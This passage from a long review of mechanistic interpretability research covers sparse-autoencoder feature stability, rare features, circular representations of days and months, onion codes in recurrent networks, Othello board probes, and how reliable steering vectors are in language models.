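In the middle row, the dictionary has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each feature's direction includes part of the direction for "a". Peng and colleagues compare such mixtures to molecules, which break up into atoms in the largest dictionary. This looks like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues described, followed by a recovery. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones, 128 instead of 32 or 64. Too strict a limit on k may therefore have caused the dip, rather than the number of features.

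The seed still affected which features were learned. In a control with the Google model, two runs with different seeds shared 91.8 percent of their features at dictionary size 512 and 87 percent at 4,096, but only 54.5 percent at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend in language models. The theory can explain it, because most features in a large dictionary must be rarer ones that the guarantee doesn't cover. But the theory doesn't determine which of the unmatched features, if any, are atomic.

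These results are the best evidence so far that a common core of features exists, but they come from only two models of an unusual kind. A language model's residual stream can contain massive activations and dense features, both of which could interfere with recovering the features in that core. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

### Features too rare to find

Even if every feature is atomic, researchers may never find most of them. Olah argued this in Anthropic's July 2024 update, after his team had extracted 13 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. These included features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also contained information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah assumed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more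 than a billion. The missing features would each be much rarer in the training data than the ones his team had found.

Olah compares rare features to dark matter, which astronomers can't observe directly. Rare features could make up the vast majority of a network's features, though each matters less because it is seldom active. He thinks it may be effectively impossible to recover features below a certain frequency unless researchers find much more efficient methods.

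Templeton and colleagues' results suggest that larger dictionaries alone won't solve the problem. They called a feature dead if it wasn't active on any of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of the features were dead in the dictionary with 1 million features, 35 percent in the one with 4 million, and 65 percent in the one with 34 million. They expected better training to reduce these numbers. But a working feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens, such as a particular coffee shop, would probably also be counted as dead.

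Olah's estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model might instead represent a shop by combining more common features for its neighborhood, its type of business and the words in its name. A much smaller dictionary could then be complete. If his estimate is right, however, the recovery principle offers little help, because it covers only features that are more common than all of the missing ones combined, and a billion rare features could together be active very often.

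## Concepts that need more than one direction

Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data included a plane in which different autoencoders found different features. Real language models seem to store the days of the week in a plane too, arranged in a circle.

### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, let a feature's value be a short list of numbers instead of a single number. Any two ordinary features could then pass as one two-dimensional feature, so the paper adds a test. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can divide it into parts that meet either of two conditions:

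- The parts are statistically independent. In the paper's example, the latitude of a place tells us nothing about its longitude.
- The parts are never active together. A "breed of dog" feature, for example, could divide into one feature for each breed.

A circle meets neither condition. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this kind of dependence. A straight line passes through at most two points of a circle, so no choice of axes makes one part inactive for most of the days. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting each condition.

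Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that need more than one direction. If an autoencoder used only two directions to represent a plane, both would have to be active for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It should therefore learn many similar directions within the plane. The researchers grouped similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

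In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable multidimensional features.

On questions such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having them isn't enough to do the task.

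To test whether the two larger models use the circles, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral and concluded that the model uses the angle to identify the day.

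### Where the model does the sum

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers these questions using ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, do something similar to moving around the circle, where two days would be two steps.

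The addition happens in layer 18, at the last token of the question. Copying the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15, depending on the sum, so the model hadn't yet subtracted 12 from totals above 12. A circle for the answer didn't reliably appear at this token until layers 22 to 25.

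This fits the earlier interventions, which changed the day at its own token, before the model had combined it with the number of days. They show that the model reads the day from the circle, but not that it adds by moving around it. Engels and colleagues called the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" for these tasks, which seems too strong for Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so Mistral might work differently.

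However, Llama's method of addition is itself multidimensional. It represents the total as a position on each of several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, so 4 and 14 have the same angle on the circle with period 10. Setting 28 neurons to zero, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer's MLP, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. Moving the activation to new angles on these circles changed the answers to the calendar questions, but the researchers had to make the vectors ten times as long as usual, so other parts of the activation may also carry the total.

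### What addition and scaling require of a curve

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah replied that whether features add and scale matters more than whether each has only one direction. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give an equation that makes Olah's requirements easier to see. In the notation used so far, it is

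a = c_1 f_1(z_1) + c_2 f_2(z_2) + … + c_m f_m(z_m)

Here z_j is the value of feature j, such as Tuesday, and f_j(z_j) is the unit vector for that value. The coefficient c_j is never negative and measures how strongly the feature is present. Each feature has its own subspace, which contains all its unit vectors. If a feature has the same unit vector for every value, its term is a coefficient times a fixed direction.

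For scaling to change only a value's strength, each value must have its own ray, a half-line that starts at the origin. Moving outward along Tuesday's ray represents Tuesday more strongly, and only a change of angle can turn Tuesday into Wednesday. Together, the days' rays form a cone. Engels and colleagues found roughly this shape in weekday activations. The direction in which the activations varied most corresponded to strength, and the circle of days appeared in the next two directions.

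Suppose a layer instead stored 3 o'clock as (3, 0) and 6 o'clock as (6, 0). As values of a "time" feature, these would break the rule, because 6 o'clock would be the same as 3 o'clock at twice the strength. We could describe the layer with an ordinary "hour" feature whose coefficient is the time, but midnight would then have a coefficient of 0, just like text that mentions no time. A curve of unit vectors avoids this problem because it stores the value separately from its strength.

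For addition to work, other features must not disturb the angle. Keeping each feature's subspace nearly orthogonal to the others is enough to ensure this, though Olah notes that it isn't strictly necessary.

The ray picture may also help explain why steering in a straight line can fail. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another. When they followed a curve fitted through all seven days, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they moved in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday points between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its length is only 22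 percent of the radius, so the model would receive only a weak signal for the right days.

Each ray is a direction, so a researcher who cares only about Tuesday can still use an ordinary probe. Olah describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. It may be better to treat the collection as one feature if the points between those directions also have a meaning, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tested similar phrases on Mistral. The activation for "very late on Tuesday" was closer to Wednesday's, and the activation for "very early on Tuesday" was closer to Monday's. This supports the idea of a continuous feature, although the evidence comes from inspecting a two-dimensional plot.

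### Why the curves ripple

The circles are less regular than they look in two-dimensional plots. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's activations for days and months in three dimensions and found that the loops also rise and fall. GPT-2's activations for years form a curve that bends through several dimensions, with the years almost perfectly in order along it.

A flat circle makes neighboring days hard to tell apart. The unit vectors for Monday and Tuesday are about 51 degrees apart, so a neuron that reads 1 for Monday reads 0.62 for Tuesday. The layer can reduce this overlap by adding a second circle, in two further dimensions, that the week goes around twice. A third circle can go around three times. If all the circles have the same size and the whole vector still has length 1, the readings are as follows:

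| Dimensions | Same day | One day away | Two days away | Three days away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.56 | −0.14 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

With six dimensions, a neuron can pick out Monday without confusing it with any other day, but Tuesday is no closer to Monday than Thursday is. The distances between days no longer reflect their order, so the layer might as well have seven separate features. Making the faster circles smaller than the first produces a rippled loop, a compromise that preserves some of the order while still helping neurons tell the days apart.

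*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a model counts the characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. The count is a single number, but the model stores it on a rippled curve that occupies more than one dimension, though far fewer dimensions than there are possible counts. According to the paper, the ripples are the best trade-off between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) adds that the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, twists these curves to estimate how far it is from the end of the line.

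Olah had warned about this problem in 2024. The variation outside a curve's two or three main directions may be what keeps nearby values apart, but it is easy to dismiss as noise when the curve looks clean in those directions.

### A sum of curved shapes

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the linear combination to an "additive mixture of manifolds." The activation is a sum of points, one from each active concept's shape. If every shape is a ray, each point is a coefficient times a fixed direction, which gives the original equation. A shape can also be a circle, a curve or a surface. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, colors lie on a bowl-shaped surface. Hue varies around the bowl, and lightness is the other dimension.

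A manifold is roughly a shape that looks flat when we zoom in far enough. Bhalla and colleagues call their use of the word "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations satisfy the strict definition. They also don't claim that networks follow their model.

The model still treats activations as sums, but it doesn't require their parts to scale, because a shape doesn't have to include weaker and stronger versions of its points. Without limits, the model would be trivial, since we could treat all of a layer's activations as one complicated shape. Bhalla and colleagues therefore require each shape to have far fewer dimensions than the activation space, and only a few shapes to be active at once.

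### How sparse autoencoders fragment a curve

Suppose the activations really are sums of such shapes. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a sparse autoencoder could represent one of them:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of directions spans the shape's subspace, and the same group is active at every point on the shape.
- Shattering: each direction covers its own part of the shape, with little overlap.
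- Dilution: many redundant directions are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which features cover a shape piece by piece. An autoencoder's sparsity penalty can favor tiling. For example, the seven days of the week might lie on a flat circle of radius 1. Two orthogonal directions span the circle's plane, but an autoencoder with non-negative coefficients would need four, two for each axis. A day halfway between two axes would then have a coefficient of 0.71 on each, for a total penalty of 1.41. If each day has its own direction, the penalty is 1. An autoencoder with enough capacity will therefore tend to learn one feature for each day, even though the days lie on one circle.

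Bhalla and colleagues first tested TopK autoencoders on artificial sums of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The autoencoders shattered the shapes when only a few features could be active at once, captured them best at an intermediate limit, and diluted them at a high one.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a shape until there were many more features than the shape had dimensions. The autoencoders had therefore preserved the shapes but spread each one across many features. Some of the features for calendar years were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade. Anyone who looked at only one of these features would miss the timeline.

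Directions that belong to one shape don't have to be similar, which is a problem for Engels and colleagues' search method. Bhalla and colleagues tested colors, days and temperatures, and found that similar directions were a poor guide to which features belonged together. It worked better to look at which features tended to be active at the same time and which tended not to be. The comparison used only three features from each of the three shapes. The better method also found an unexpected shape that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

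Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling could explain why autoencoders with different random seeds learn different features. Tiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded to things like punctuation, which don't obviously lie on a continuous scale.

### A circle made from twelve words

A circle in the activations can form without a multidimensional feature. The months also form a circle in the toy network of Prieto and colleagues, where each word is a separate feature. In Wikipedia, "January" shares a passage with "February" or "December" more often than with "August". Applying PCA directly to the records of which months appear in which passages gives the same circle, without a network.

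Each month is still an ordinary feature with one direction. A linear decoder could recover 98 percent of the variation in the month words, even though no two of their directions were orthogonal. When a passage mentions both January and July, the activation is the sum of both vectors, but a feature that represents the current month as an angle can have only one value at a time.

In this network, the circle comes from a shortage of dimensions. Given twelve artificial features with the same kind of cyclic correlation, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and all orthogonal to each other when it had twelve.

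*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for word embeddings. It assumes that how often two months appear together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the time between them. The month vectors must then consist of circles with different frequencies. In the case that best matches real text, higher-frequency circles are smaller, which also explains the ripples. The circle remains even when these embeddings have plenty of dimensions, because they learn which words occur together instead of reproducing the words in each passage.

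The circle of months also remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months appearing together. Words like "ski" and "beach" have seasons too, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the months' order. The time of year evidently affects much of the vocabulary, so the circle may reflect this underlying variable more than the relations among the twelve month names. It therefore looks more like one feature whose value is the time of year than a group of separate features.

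Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature represents a quantity that a linear probe can recover, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. Several value-coding features together can form a map or a circle even if nothing in the data is correlated.

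To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to give the compass direction between pairs of large US cities, such as north-west for Seattle from Denver. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network nevertheless learned a map, and probes trained on some of the cities placed the rest correctly. The researchers did the same with a network for modular addition, in which numbers lie on circles. They then removed either the directions that stored these values or everything else:

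| Network | Unchanged | Only the value directions left | Value directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Prieto and colleagues propose telling the two kinds apart by checking whether a shape matches how often its parts occur together. If it does, it probably consists of presence-coding features. This test works for their toy networks, but it would be hard to apply to months in a language model. Months occur together in a cyclic pattern, but representing them as values would also be useful, because people ask the model to count them.

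### Position stored as size

All the shapes so far are compatible with addition, and most are compatible with scaling. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that breaks the scaling condition. It was found in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector after each one. The networks had to memorize up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order.

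The smallest networks mostly gave each token one direction, whatever its position in the sequence, and encoded the position in the vector's length. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer at a time.

For example, suppose token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the first, second and third positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA becomes

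(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The vector points almost exactly along A, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The B component is now larger, so the network outputs B and subtracts 0.1 times B. This leaves (0.01, 0), so the final output is A.

A linear probe can't read the second token from this code. If the second token is A, the first coordinate is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11. If it is B, the first coordinate is 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01. No threshold separates these two groups, and the second coordinate doesn't help because the two coordinates always add up to 1.11. The token is stored in the second digit of a number, much like the fractional part of 7.4 in the earlier example of packing two quantities into one number.

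Csordás and colleagues tested for three kinds of code by trying to edit the memorized sequence. They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighboring tokens. For the onion code, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for the position. The table shows how often each edit worked, with the number of dimensions in the network's vector at the top:

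| Type of edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95 percent of the sequences correctly, but the linear edits almost never worked on them. The networks with 512 or more dimensions had a separate subspace for each position. The onion edit also worked on these networks, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The researchers think the edit can imitate the order in which large networks fill their subspaces, partly because it can scale each coordinate by a different amount.

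Whether a network learns an onion code depends on more than its size. Small networks that didn't receive their own output as input learned linear codes for the same kind of task. Without this feedback, a network can't remove the token it has just produced, so an onion code would be of little use. An onion code also suits only tasks that need the tokens in a fixed order, because the network can't go straight to the fifth token, for example.

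### Which cases fit the equation

| What the network stores | How it stores it | Does it fit the linear combination? |
|---|---|---|
| Month words in the toy network | A coefficient of 0 or 1 for each of 12 directions | Yes, as it stands |
| City coordinates in the compass network | Two coefficients | Yes, as it stands |
| Days and months in language models | An angle on a circle | If a term can be multidimensional |
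| Sums in Llama 3.1 8B | Angles on several circles | If a term can be multidimensional |
| Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku | A position on a rippled curve | If a term can be multidimensional |
| Token positions in small GRUs | The length of a vector | No |

The boundary between the first two groups depends on what we count as a feature. A point on a circle is the cosine of its angle times one direction plus the sine times another, so the original equation can describe it exactly. Prieto and colleagues accept sine and cosine as two value-coding features, at least in the network for modular addition. Engels and colleagues would call the circle one feature, because the sine and cosine don't vary independently. Lee and colleagues list circles as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but Olah's version allows them.

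The onion code is harder to accommodate, even though it is also a sum of vectors. "A in second place" and "A in third place" would have to be separate features with the same direction, and a larger coefficient would mean a different position instead of more of the same thing. Allowing multidimensional terms doesn't solve this, because all the positions share the same subspace. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models could learn similar codes, because they must fit many features into relatively few dimensions. They didn't test this, and Lee and colleagues' survey lists the code only in GRUs.

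## Evidence from reading and changing activations

Csordás and colleagues studied how small GRUs store a sequence by editing the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the edited version. Probes alone would have shown what information a person can decode from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Most evidence about linear representations comes from either probing or editing activations, and researchers sometimes use one to support a claim that needs the other.

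### A hypothesis about one feature

The specific hypotheses that Lee and colleagues propose come in two kinds. A claim about "representation formation" is that a linear function can read a feature from a layer, and a claim about "representation use" is that the rest of the network relies on it. Once researchers have fixed the model, the layer, the inputs, the feature, a measure of error and a tolerance ε, the formation claim is that some matrix W and some constant vector β satisfy

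average error of (W a + β) ≤ ε

where a is the layer's activation vector and W a + β is the estimate of the feature's value.

For a yes-or-no property, we can count a wrong answer as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0. The average error is then one minus the probe's accuracy, so ε = 0.05 means that some linear probe is right on at least 95 percent of the inputs. If the best linear probe reaches only 75 percent, the claim is false. Under the weak version of the hypothesis, researchers could dismiss that result as an exception, but here they can't. They have to choose ε in advance, because almost any property passes if ε is large enough.

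The use claim also requires a specified change to the activation. If the change sets the feature to a new value, the output should change as it would if the feature really had that value. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies a test like this to models that control robots. Suppose a probe reads the height of a mug from such a model's activations. The paper distinguishes three results:

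- Weak decodability: the probe works on new scenes similar to those in its training data.
- Strong decodability: the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right height after researchers alter the scene.
- Steerability: when researchers shift the activation until the probe reads a different height, the robot acts as it would if the mug were at that height.

The middle test can reveal that a probe relies on something else that usually varies with height, such as the position of the robot's arm. But it doesn't show that the model uses the height.

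A drawback of these narrow claims is that a result for one model may not hold for the next. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers gather evidence.

### King and queen

The idea that directions have meanings became popular through word embeddings. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". This suggests a way to answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" One subtracts the vector for a from the vector for b, adds the vector for c, and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

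GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, answered 75 percent of analogy questions correctly on one test. On BATS, a larger and broader test, its accuracy fell below 30 percent because the questions were different, not because the vectors were worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether a relation looks linear depends on the embedding, the relation and the test data, so the claim that word vectors represent relations linearly is too general to be true or false.

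Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites a well-known error in vector arithmetic, where "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "homemaker". The step from "man" to "woman" changed the occupation as well as the gender. We would expect this if the directions for gender and occupation aren't orthogonal, so the error doesn't show that gender has no direction.

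### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer trained to predict a legal next move from a list of earlier moves. The model was given only the moves, not the rules or the board. Nonlinear probes could still recover the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. The network therefore seemed to store important variables nonlinearly.

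In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model and changed only the labels. Their linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Probe | Accuracy at the worst layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
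| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8 percent accuracy, and linear probes on an untrained model reached at most 37 percent.

The new labels suit the task better because the rules for legal moves are the same for both players. They also explain why linear probes did poorly with the old labels. A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is yours and white is about to move. Color is therefore the exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute from a sum of the two. About 30 squares are empty on average over a full game, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colors of the rest would be about 73 percent accurate. The linear color probes were hardly more accurate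 than that.

The first experiment showed that the model doesn't represent colors linearly, but the model could still represent the board linearly, because colors are only one way to describe a board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also compared the two sets of labels and got almost the same accuracy with "mine" and "yours", from 90.8 to 99.5 percent. Its linear probe even worked on a model with a single layer.

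A researcher who is free to relabel a feature until a linear probe works can defend the hypothesis against any result, so the new labels needed to predict something else. Nanda and colleagues checked whether they did by changing the board.

The researchers took 1,000 positions and chose one square in each. To turn a "yours" disc into a "mine" disc, they added that square's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, to erase a disc, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The 2022 study's more complicated method, which repeatedly adjusts the activation using a nonlinear probe, left an average of 0.12 errors for flipped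 discs and 0.11 for erased ones.

This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions, because the rules of Othello determine which outputs are right. But the model can also find legal moves without first working out the whole board. In the second half of the game, it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it takes shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in those positions, with only 0.11 errors, so a model can use a direction without relying on it alone.

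### The Golden Gate Bridge

No fixed rules determine what a language model should output after an edit to its activations, so researchers usually have to judge the text. The best-known case involves a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text.

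For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues set out to show separately that the bridge is present in the context when the feature is active and that changing the feature has a matching effect on behavior. When they held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Holding a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its highest observed value made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

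Another feature, for errors in computer code, was a better test because raising and lowering it had opposite effects. When the researchers raised it on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they lowered it on code with a bug, Claude predicted what the code would have printed without the bug. They had worked out the features' meanings only from the texts that activated them, so these experiments could have shown that the meanings were wrong.

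The size of the changes weakens this evidence. Ordinary text never raises a feature to ten times its maximum, and doing so could have effects that the feature doesn't have at normal values. The researchers also chose these features partly because they were easy to interpret. The experiments support the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features have directions and that Claude uses them.

### Behaviors that steer well and badly

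Researchers can steer a model without a sparse autoencoder. In the most common method, contrastive activation addition, they collect examples with and without some behavior, average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. They then add the difference, v, to the model's activations a while it generates text. If b_j · a is the reading of feature j, adding v changes it by b_j · v. Adding v therefore changes the reading of every feature whose reading vector isn't orthogonal to v, whether or not the researchers intended it.

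Braun tried to explain why steering works much better for some behaviors than for others. The study used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. For each behavior, Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. Some behaviors were easy to steer, but for others the vector had little effect on average and pushed many answers the wrong way.

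If activations are linear combinations of feature vectors, steering should be more reliable when the differences between paired activations are close to parallel. Two activations that differ only in feature j have a difference that is a multiple of f_j, so all the pairs for one behavior should have parallel differences. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with that average. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) also average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it, so the average describes neither pair well.

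Braun found that behaviors whose activation differences were closer to parallel had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Steering also worked better when the vector's direction clearly separated the two groups of activations. About 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most cases, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the unreliable steering. Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for many behaviors, which the model may represent nonlinearly. The correlations fit that explanation, but they could also arise because the paired answers to some questions differ in many ways besides the behavior.

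Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction for a behavior. Braun wrote the training prompts in seven ways, for example with or without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well.

### The best probe is a poor steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and steering in three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The best vectors for reading and steering can differ because feature directions overlap, as with "cat" and "happy". They can also differ because activations within a group, such as true statements or false ones, vary more in some directions than in others. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones is (2, 2). Within each group,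 the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1.

The best linear probe gives most weight to the less noisy coordinate. Its direction is proportional to (2/9, 2/1), or (1, 9). Along this direction, the group averages are 2.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.3 along (1, 1). But to move a typical false statement to where the true ones are, we have to add (2, 2). Adding a multiple of (1, 9) would mostly change the second coordinate.

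Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes. Moving activations further along a direction usually increases all of its effects, so they compared the directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the difference between the averages. When used to steer truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of that difference. When used to steer sentiment, it worked about as well as the difference, although directions closer to the difference worked even better. Across ten layers, three models and both concepts, the best steering directions lay on the expected side of the best probes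 in 59 of 60 cases.

If steering with a probe's direction fails, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, because the direction may work for reading the feature but not for steering.

The same study steered the models toward saying "I don't know" on 4,000 questions about little-known facts. For each question, the researchers had collected one main answer and five random samples. They called a wrong answer uncertain if at most two of the samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did. The table gives the increase in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points:

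| Model | Uncertain errors, steering vector | Uncertain errors, random vector | Confident errors, steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 1 | 2 |

If the researchers had tested only confident errors, they might have concluded that the models barely use this direction. Random vectors also had some effect on uncertain answers, which a small push in almost any direction can change, so steering counts as evidence only if it has a larger effect than random vectors do. Among questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly, steering corrected 3 to 11 percent of the wrong answers, but random vectors corrected about the same share.

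### Predicting which concepts will steer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a quick test to run before steering. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from a middle or late layer, skipping the remaining layers. For each concept, Billa measured how often the most likely token was already the right answer, took the score from the best layer, and compared it with the largest effect of steering.

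Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and similar prompts, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. The score for continents was about 0.7, and steering in Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of the chosen continent by 0.77. Concepts that depend on whether a number is odd or even scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. The test didn't work across very different tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, where the correlation was only 0.18 and could easily have been due to chance.

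Steering worked only in later layers of Gemma 2 2B. In the middle of the model, it did almost nothing. A small nonlinear network could recover the right answer there more than 70 percent of the time for all five main tasks, but the output matrix never could.

The output matrix is only one linear map, and another linear probe might have read the answers from the middle layers. The gap between the nonlinear network and the output matrix therefore doesn't imply that those layers store the answers nonlinearly, although Billa interprets it that way. Billa does acknowledge that the score measures agreement with this particular map. The high correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because the experiment measured steering by the probability of a single next token, which favors vectors that already point toward that token in the output matrix.

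*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports exceptions to Billa's rule involving function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. These vectors often worked at layers where the logit lens couldn't find the answer. A version of the lens with a correction for each layer also failed in 93 percent of these cases. Nonlinear probes found the answer in five of ten cases. A likely explanation is that these vectors control what later layers do instead of supplying the answer. A researcher who looks for the answer would then be testing for the wrong feature, as were those who looked for black and white discs.

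### A readable failure that nobody could correct

Steering works well on refusal, which is a fairly simple behavior. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to use steering to correct mistakes in reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. Liu called a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was long and the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. These mistakes are promising targets because the model can evidently find the right answer.

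A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6 percent accuracy. This signal is weak, since always choosing the more common category would have given 66.7 percent, but it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Liu then tried 29 kinds of linear steering on 1,273 questions, with different vectors, layers and strengths. None improved the model's accuracy. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

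Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction is entangled with the computation of the answer. About 88 percent of that direction was shared with the general difference between right and wrong answers, and steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. By the same measure, the refusal direction shared almost nothing with other directions. But two behaviors are too few to establish a rule.

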